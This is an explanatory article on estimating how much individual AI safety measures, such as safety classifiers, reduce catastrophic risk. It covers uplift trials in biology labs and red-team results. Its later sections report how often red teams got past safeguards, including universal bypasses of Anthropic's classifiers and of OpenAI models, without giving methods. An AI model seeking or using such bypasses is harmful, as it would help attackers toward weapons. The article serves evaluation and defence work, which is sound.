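# Measuring how much a single AI safety intervention reduces catastrophic risk

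## What does it mean for one intervention to reduce catastrophic risk, and why can this not be observed?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale, such as an epidemic that kills hundreds of thousands of people or a permanent loss of human control over the technology. There are many ways to try to lower this risk. An AI developer can train a classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests. A legislature can require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders. A foundation can fund research on why models deceive. Each measure takes money or time, or causes inconvenience, so anyone choosing between them would like to know how much risk each one removes. Researchers who try to find out borrow methods from medicine, safety engineering and forecasting, but nearly all their evidence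 is indirect because of how the quantity they are trying to measure is defined.

### A difference between two probabilities

The marginal risk reduction of a measure is how much adding it to the measures already in place lowers the probability of a catastrophe. It equals the probability of the catastrophe over some period without the measure, minus the probability over the same period with it, all else being equal. A negative value means the measure increases the risk.

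An intervention's effect is the difference between the risk with it and the risk there would have been without it, including how others react to it. If a refusal sends an attacker to a rival company's model, or a good filter leads a developer to release a more dangerous system, those reactions are part of the effect. If another foundation would have paid for the same study anyway, a grant for it reduces risk by almost nothing, however good the study turns out to be. Credit can also be counted more than once. If a result needed three organisations and would have failed had any one been missing, each can claim all of it, and the claims add up to three times the actual result. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) points to Shapley values as the remedy in principle. These divide the credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which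 the contributors could have joined.

A baseline is the state of the world against which a change in risk is measured, and the word has two uses that are easy to confuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, which is the right choice for estimating how much risk AI adds. For estimating how much a new safeguard reduces risk, the baseline has to include the existing AI systems and their protections, because the safeguard's effect depends on both.

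### Units

In the survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If a measure halved that risk, the absolute reduction would be 0.15 percentage points and the relative reduction would be 50%. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) distinguishes a relative reduction by a fraction f, which takes a risk r to (1 − f)r, from an absolute reduction by f, which takes it to r − f. So "a 20% reduction" of a 30% risk leaves 24% if the reduction is relative and 10% if it is absolute.

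A relative figure doesn't show how large the risk was, since halving a one-in-a-million risk and halving a one-in-ten risk are both 50% reductions. An absolute figure can be larger simply because the risk started higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 risks on a five-point scale, with and without pragmatic mitigation efforts. Mean ratings were between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower with mitigation, and the drop was larger for risks rated more severe. The experts may have thought mitigation works better for those risks, but the paper acknowledges that the pattern may also arise because higher ratings have more room to fall.

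People express small absolute changes in risk in basis points, a unit borrowed from finance, or in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something equally permanent.

| | Percentage points | Basis points | Microdooms (existential catastrophe only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 basis point | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
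| 1 microdoom | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

Halving the epidemic risk reduces it by 15 basis points a year. This is not a reduction of 1,500 microdooms, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people falls far short of ending humanity. Converting it to microdooms would require an estimate of how often such an epidemic grows into an existential catastrophe.

Every such number also needs a time period, because a small reduction in yearly risk can add up to a much larger reduction in lifetime risk. If the risk is r in each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N years is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Over an 80-year lifetime, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 21%, and a yearly risk of 0.15% to about 11%. So the measure that lowers yearly risk by 15 basis points lowers lifetime risk by about 1,000 basis points, or 10 percentage points, if it keeps working for all 80 years. If it works for one year and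 then fails, it lowers lifetime risk by only about 12 basis points.

Some authors work instead with a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the conversion: a hazard of 0.01 a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year, and the probability for the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11%. Gan also separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, which lowers the monthly risk from those steps but not their total risk, and the extra months add danger from the models already in use. Unless people use the extra time to make the models safer, the slowdown reduces risk per month but increases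 it over the whole period.

Risk also depends on how severe the harm would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) follows an international safety standard in defining risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Multiplying the two, and summing over the ways harm can occur, gives the expected harm. For example, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a hypothetical jump in what AI systems enable science graduates to do. It concludes that the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which it equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends as much on the guess about severity as on the guess about likelihood. Under these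 estimates, a safeguard that only removed the AI's help could lower the yearly probability by at most 0.85 percentage points, back to the original 0.15%.

The same reduction in the probability of a catastrophe can prevent different amounts of expected harm. Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which $250 billion buys a 1% relative cut in the risk of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity. In one version of their model, this costs $18 to $50 per future year of life saved. Thorstad keeps the 1% cut but accounts for other threats that might end humanity, which could prevent those future years from being lived. If the total risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life. If it is 1% a century, the cost barely changes. Both results assume that the risk stays constant from century to century, which many people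 who work on existential risk would dispute.

### Too few catastrophes to count

Imagine a clinical trial with worlds in place of patients. One group of worlds has the measure and runs a yearly risk of 0.15%; the other lacks it and runs 0.3%. A statistician counts the catastrophes in each arm. By the usual conventions, the trial should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (its power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of world-years that each arm needs:

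n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.003, p₂ is 0.0015, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. The squared term is 7.84, the sum in the numerator is about 0.00449, and the denominator is 0.00000225. So n is about 15,600 years in each arm, roughly three times the length of written history. Over that time, we would expect about 47 catastrophes without the measure and 23 with it. These figures are for a measure that halves the risk, which would be a great success. Detecting a fall of one basis point, from 0.30% to 0.29%, would take about 4.6 million years in each arm.

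Engineers have met the same obstacle in fields with far more data. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show this with 95% confidence. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Safer cars would take longer to test because there would be fewer crashes to count.

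Carmakers can gather data on rare failures faster by running more cars at once, but there is only one world in which to observe a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 114,155 aircraft-years. With 10,000 aircraft in the air round the clock, the industry would accumulate that many hours in under twelve years.

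The formula Kalra and Paddock use for failure-free miles of driving also works for years. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 0.3%, we would need about 1,000 years without one. Fifty years without one would rule out only a yearly risk above roughly 6%. Such a record is still informative. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on how likely they are. But the bound is far too loose to show the effect of one safeguard.

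### Only one world to watch

The definition compares two worlds, and people live in only one of them, so more time would not solve the problem. Once a developer has installed a filter, nobody can see what that year would have been like without it. Statisticians face this problem in every causal question. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so medical researchers give the drug to a random half of many similar patients and compare averages. But for existential risk, as NunoSempere writes, "we can't boot up different possible worlds".

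Comparing outcomes before and after a measure is introduced does not isolate its effect, because the models, the attackers and the other safeguards also change. Even if they stayed the same, the outcome would provide little evidence. Suppose an analyst is unsure whether a measure halved the 0.3% risk or did nothing, and a year passes without a catastrophe. The probability of such a year is 99.85% if the measure halved the risk and 99.7% if it did nothing, so the analyst should raise the odds that it worked by a factor of only about 1.0015. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. People would probably treat it as proof that the measure had failed, but it would only double the odds that the measure had done nothing.

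Randomising a measure across parts of the world is of limited help, because an epidemic that starts in a country without the measure can spread to countries with it. NunoSempere suggests looking at intermediate results instead, such as whether lobbying gets a law passed, or how people who barely won a place on a research fellowship fare compared with people who barely missed one. Most of these samples are also too small, though several cohorts of a fellowship might together be large enough. These results also don't show whether the law or the researcher's career averts a catastrophe.

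### From the measure to the harm

Measures differ in how many steps separate them from the harm they are meant to prevent. For example, a research project produces a technique for making models refuse dangerous requests, a developer adopts it, the model answers fewer such requests, fewer attacks succeed, and fewer people die. Measures near the start of such a chain, such as research, training people and setting standards, are called upstream. Measures that act close to the harm, such as filters, DNA-order screening and emergency response, are called downstream.

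Invented numbers can show how the distance between an intervention and a catastrophe affects the estimated risk reduction. Suppose a research project has a 20% chance of producing a technique, and the developer then has a 50% chance of adopting it. Once in use, the technique cuts the dangerous requests that the model answers by 40%. Attackers have other sources of help, so successful attacks fall by only 30% as much, or 12%. If deaths per attack stay the same, deaths also fall by 12%. A yearly risk of 0.3% would then fall by 3.6 basis points once the technique is adopted. The research funder must also multiply by the 20% and 50% chances, which gives an expected reduction of 0.36 basis points.

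The funder's estimate is also less certain. If each of its four percentages could be wrong by a factor of two, and all the errors ran in the same direction, the funder's estimate would be wrong by a factor of 16 and the other estimate by a factor of 4. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical errors would be factors of about 4 and 2.7. The product of independent guesses is still proportionally less certain than any one of them, so NunoSempere's claim that multiplying many wide distributions often gives narrower ones is true only in comparison with multiplying all the extremes together.

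Upstream work does not necessarily achieve less. Ten developers might adopt the technique and use it for years, and in Gan's model safety knowledge continues to protect every later and stronger system. But Gan has to assume how much protection a month of research provides. "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard," Gan writes.

Some links are easier to measure than others. A test can show how many dangerous requests a model answers, but estimates of adoption rest mostly on judgement. Even a careful measurement of one link doesn't show how much that link affects the overall risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical trial in which access to AI made people five times as successful at laboratory work. They associated that result with only a doubling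 of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Four kinds of evidence go into such chains. Trials randomly assign people to work with or without a tool, such as an AI system, and compare how well they do. In red-team tests, skilled attackers or attacking programs try to defeat a safeguard, and the testers record how often they succeed and how much effort it takes. Expert estimates are numerical answers that specialists and experienced forecasters give to questions no experiment can settle. Risk models multiply quantities from all these sources, such as the number of attackers and the deaths per attack, to get a probability or an expected harm.

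Much of what AI developers publish is scores for what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues insist that these scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. The output is difficult to check because, as Murray and colleagues say, there is still very little data on harm directly traceable to AI.

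## What do uplift trials measure?

Uplift is how much access to an AI system raises a person's success at a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Researchers measure it in randomized trials where everyone attempts the same task. Half the participants are randomly assigned to use an AI system and the internet, and the rest use only the internet. If 10% succeed without AI and 15% with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

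An uplift trial measures the chance that someone who attempts the technical work succeeds. That success is only one of the steps that lead to a catastrophe.

### A ceiling on what a safeguard can achieve

Uplift matters for valuing safeguards because withholding a model's help cannot remove more risk than that help adds. Suppose the same number of attackers try each year, and a successful attack does the same harm whether or not they used AI. With the internet alone a fraction p₀ of them would succeed, and with an unprotected model a fraction p₁. A perfect safeguard takes them back to p₀, so the largest relative reduction in risk it could achieve is

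(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/U

where U is the uplift ratio, p₁/p₀. If the uplift is 1.5, a safeguard can remove at most a third of the risk, and if it is 5, at most 80%. If U is 1, the safeguard removes nothing, even if no attacker ever gets past it.

The true ceiling could be higher than this, because AI may encourage people to try who would never have tried without it, and a safeguard could deter them. A developer that spots a dangerous request and reports the user might also stop someone who would have succeeded with the internet alone. The ceiling could also be lower, because an attacker refused by one model can often turn to another, and then loses only the difference in uplift between the two.

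Measuring that difference takes a trial in which every participant has a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, piloted such a trial in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A biological version of this trial would measure how much an attacker loses when a developer restricts access to its best model but leaves an older one available.

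A trial meant to estimate the most uplift that models could provide also has to run with their safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, the trial measures only the help they don't block.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published uplift trial in a physical laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, without instructions and with low-risk materials, on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

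Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group, who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to testing them with no safeguards. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before assignment. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered in advance that their main measure of success was finishing all three core tasks.

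| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The main result rests on five people in the internet group and four in the other group. The ratio is 0.79, slightly in favour of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

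Results on individual tasks and steps suggest some benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. The largest gap was in cell culture, where it fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was significant, at 80% with AI against 62.5% without. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people after random assignment, and having AI may have affected who stayed. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the increased chance of a false positive.

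### What the trial was too small to exclude

The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that wide. The tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 320 people in each group.

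After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a further ("post-hoc") model to the results of all five tasks together. Each task informs the estimates for the others, and the model allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates an uplift of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, including tasks that nobody in the trial attempted, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the headline result only by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with such a task. For the core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

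This is reasonable evidence against a fivefold or tenfold uplift for novices with mid-2025 models, but poor evidence against a doubling. The data don't support a conclusion of "no difference", though the headline "no significant difference" is easy to misread that way.

Putting the estimate for the core tasks into the ceiling formula gives a ceiling of 24%, or 57% at the top of the interval. Suppose that the entire 0.3% yearly epidemic risk from the survey in the previous section came from novices using these models without safeguards, and that the risk they posed was proportional to their success in the laboratory. A perfect safeguard would then lower the yearly risk by about 7 basis points, or by 17 at the top of the interval. At the bottom, where AI makes novices less successful, the safeguard would increase the risk by about 13 basis points because it would send them back to better sources.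 Participants in both groups did name YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Plans, test questions and written protocols

Most uplift studies involve no laboratory work. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation asked people to plan a biological attack on paper, some with an AI model and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. But the participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the study didn't measure what models without safeguards would add. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 in the same year used a version with weaker safeguards. The participants were 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. In each group, some people had the model and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points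 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was significant. These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

Newer studies done on computers find much larger effects than the laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The lower end of this interval is almost the same as the upper end of the laboratory one, which makes it hard to treat test questions as a substitute for laboratory work.

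However, the study by Zhang and colleagues was small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, and 47 with a technical background did the programming tasks, most of them one task each. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the underlying success rates at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the novices still got most answers wrong. Since nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, the safeguards must have let much of the uplift through.

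Developers run their own trials before releasing a model. Anthropic ran two for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, including one on writing a virology protocol. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's report, the average score rose from 0.27 without the model to 0.68 with it. A protocol that scores 2.5 times as high isn't necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work, and protocols written with the model still contained 4.3 critical failures on average.

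For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on difficult biological problems. In the passages of its report quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, the comparison with working without AI rests on opinion. Graders guessed that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, and 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have done the work without it in the 16 hours allowed. Neither is a substitute for a control group. People who have just finished a task with a tool are poor judges of how they would have managed without it.

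### How well do novices in 2025 stand in for attackers now?

A trial measures a model and its user together, and the user is often the weaker part. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of practical virology questions, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and recent models working alone between 55% and 61%. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a similar result from an experiment in which nearly 1,300 volunteers tried to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. Those who used chatbots did worse than the chatbots did alone. An attacker who had longer than the eight weeks of Active Site's trial to learn to use AI well might get much more from it than the participants did.

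The models also made mistakes, and their bad advice explains some of the failures. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the cloning task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI, and found that only 29 people had made all the right choices on paper before their last attempt. By that count, 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded, rather than 21%. The 29 may have been the most capable participants, so 41% is probably too high for everyone else. The paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

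Their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience for protection. Anthropic already assumes that its newer models can help, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 it judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. This doesn't contradict the Active Site result, which concerns models from a year earlier. But nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, so any estimate of how much novice uplift has grown since 2025 relies on judgement.

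People who succeed at a trial's tasks might still fail at a real project. Active Site left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the steps. Even within the trial, success rates for single tasks did not predict how many people would finish all three core tasks. Multiplying the three rates, which assumes they are independent, would predict that 1.2% of the internet group and 2.0% of the AI group finish all three, an uplift of about 1.7 times. The actual figures were 6.6% for the internet group and 5.2% for the AI group. The rates were not independent because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, and nobody could start virus production without first passing cell culture. A risk model that multiplied the separate rates would have underestimated how often novices succeed and predicted an uplift that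 the trial did not find.

Skilled attackers may get more out of the same model than unskilled ones, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. But someone who would succeed at a task 80% of the time without AI has little room to improve at it, since the uplift ratio cannot exceed 1.25. For such people the greater worry is help with work they couldn't otherwise do, such as designing a new weapon. Anthropic judges that its models still fall short there, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cites failures that limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, argues in a post for METR (2026) that trials with expert teams are essential but will be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

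Righetti would like large trials about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. He points out that most of the cost is fixed, so giving participants another model is fairly easy. Researchers could also add a third group with a safeguarded version of the same model, to measure directly how much of the uplift the safeguard removes. But at 2025 success rates, even if the model doubled participants' success and the safeguard removed all of that uplift, the trial would need hundreds of people in each group to detect the safeguard's effect.

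## What does a red-team success rate say about a safeguard?

Uplift limits how much risk a safeguard could remove, but the amount it removes also depends on how hard it is to defeat. Developers and governments pay red teams to test this. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a method of getting past a safeguard. A universal bypass works on most or all of the dangerous questions in a field. Developers worry most about universal bypasses because someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions.

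A red-team result can be the share of attempts that succeed, the hours of work it takes to find a universal bypass, or how much of the model's ability remains when the bypass is in use. Each has to be read alongside the number of harmless requests the safeguard refuses by mistake, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but make the model unusable.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

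Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which check both users' requests and the model's answers. It trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution").

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a contest to defeat a prototype safeguard. The 183 active participants could win up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. The participants spent about 4,700 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. However, the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

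Anthropic then built a more usable version to block questions about chemical weapons. Its post accompanying the paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated attacks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The low refusal rate was therefore measured on a different system from the one that withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal bypass.

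In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to bypass a version of the safeguard and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a bypass that Anthropic judged to be universal.

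A success rate also depends on which attacks the testers count. Sharma and colleagues tested models on a sample of queries from the original contest. A model with ordinary refusal training but no classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14% of them, and with both classifiers the rate was 0.5%. But even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%, probably because participants had changed the questions so much in trying to disguise them. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the same attacks on an unprotected model.

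*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the older design with three successors. The exchange classifier judges each answer together with the request that led to it. The two-stage system screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. The production system uses even less compute for the first screening, by reading the model's internal activity. The table counts "high-risk" bypasses, in which the model answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

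| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in compute is large and clear. The evidence that the production system is harder to defeat is weaker, because it depends on a count of one high-risk bypass in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would yield 3.7 such bypasses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the prizes between some of the tests.

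The improvement in wrongful refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues put the previous generation at 0.073% in their own comparison, which makes the drop about a third. The two-stage system refused fewer requests than the production system that followed it.

### How much help survives a bypass

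Getting past a safeguard often makes the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two bypasses on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. Its accuracy was 74.2% normally, 49% with one bypass and 32.3% with the other. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. One bypass therefore preserved about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other about 15%. A test that counted both as successes would miss this difference. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find bypasses that impair the model less.

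Sharma and colleagues estimate how much partial help benefits someone working through a process with many steps. The best participant in their contest got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and partial information otherwise. If only detailed answers helped, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent, but the tasks in the Active Site trial were not.

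Imperfect grading can also inflate the success rate, making a safeguard look weaker than it is. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mostly exploited the scoring system, with answers that earned points but were less helpful than an unprotected model's.

### A rate per attempt is not a rate per attacker

An attacker can try more than once, so the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 4.4% success rate per attempt, the chance is 36% after 10 attempts and 89% after 50.

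In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same formula, if the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about eight to have an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals, and only one or two for Sol's. OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards, so an attacker who gets past the model's own refusals may still be blocked or detected.

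But attempts are not independent. Suppose 4.4% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest always fail. The success rate per attempt is still 4.4%, but after 50 attempts each, only 4.4% of the attackers have succeeded, not 89%. If attackers differ in skill and each one's chance of success stays the same from attempt to attempt, the formula overestimates how many of them get through. Success was concentrated in Anthropic's public test, where participants averaged nearly 900 chats each but only four of the 339 got the model to answer all eight questions.

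The formula can instead understate the chance of success for attackers who learn. They may learn from a failed attempt what to change, so their fiftieth attempt can be much more likely to succeed than their first. Once someone has a universal bypass, nearly every later request succeeds, both for them and for anyone they share it with. Four successes among 339 people working separately could become 339 if one of the four published the method. A success rate of 4.4% per attempt could therefore mean that anywhere from a few percent of attackers to nearly all of them get through.

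The formula also counts a single answer as success. An attacker who needed answers to eight questions and made 50 independent attempts at each would have about a 41% chance of getting all eight. They would also have to recognise which answers were correct. Anthropic points out that this was easy in its public test because an automatic grader judged each answer, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were correct.

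### Hours until someone finds a universal bypass

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measures how long its experts take to find a universal bypass. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Finding a bypass took 10 minutes of expert time for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The experts could use an already public method on the earlier system but had to invent their own for the later one.

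This is real progress, but it is uneven. The institute has found a universal bypass in every system it has tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, one of its researchers, says a bypass took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also says open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so more capable models are not reliably harder to defeat. The institute thinks the amount of work the developer puts into its defences matters most.

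In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on requests for help with cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal bypass. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the bypass worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards. It is also not directly comparable with the seven hours for biology, which is one of the areas developers defend most heavily.

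Hours reported from contests need to be read differently, because most participants never find a bypass. The person who found the one high-risk bypass of Anthropic's production system took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent about 1,736. If everyone had been equally skilled and bypasses had turned up at a constant rate, the best estimate of the average time to find one would be the total hours divided by the number found, or about 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure may be a fair guide to what a determined expert can do, but not to what a typical participant can do. An estimate of risk would also need to include how many attackers would give up before finding a bypass, which neither figure measures.

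### When every attempt fails

Cunningham and colleagues found no universal bypass of the production system. How high could the true success rate still be? If it is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be 0.1%, and at that rate a million attempts would produce about a thousand successes.

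The production system withstood about 198,000 attempts, which puts the upper bound at one universal bypass per 66,000 attempts. This is too optimistic, because many of those attempts were variations on one another by the same people. Counting hours or people may be better. Red-teamers found no universal bypass in 1,736 hours, which is compatible with a rate of about one every 580 hours. In the contest for the original prototype, none of the 183 active participants found one, so up to 1.6% of similar people might have been able to. The result of the later public test, in which one of 339 participants found a universal bypass, was within that bound.

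Counting people still doesn't help if the real attackers are more skilled than the participants. Contest participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding a universal bypass, which would suggest that at most one in 190,000 attempts would succeed. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the contest found universal bypasses, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

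### Predicting rare failures from small tests

Developers may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. The rule of three gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing.

Their method relies on the randomness in a model's answers. A request the model refuses once might get a harmful answer if someone sends it again. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They can often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even when it is far too small for the behaviour to show up in a few trials.

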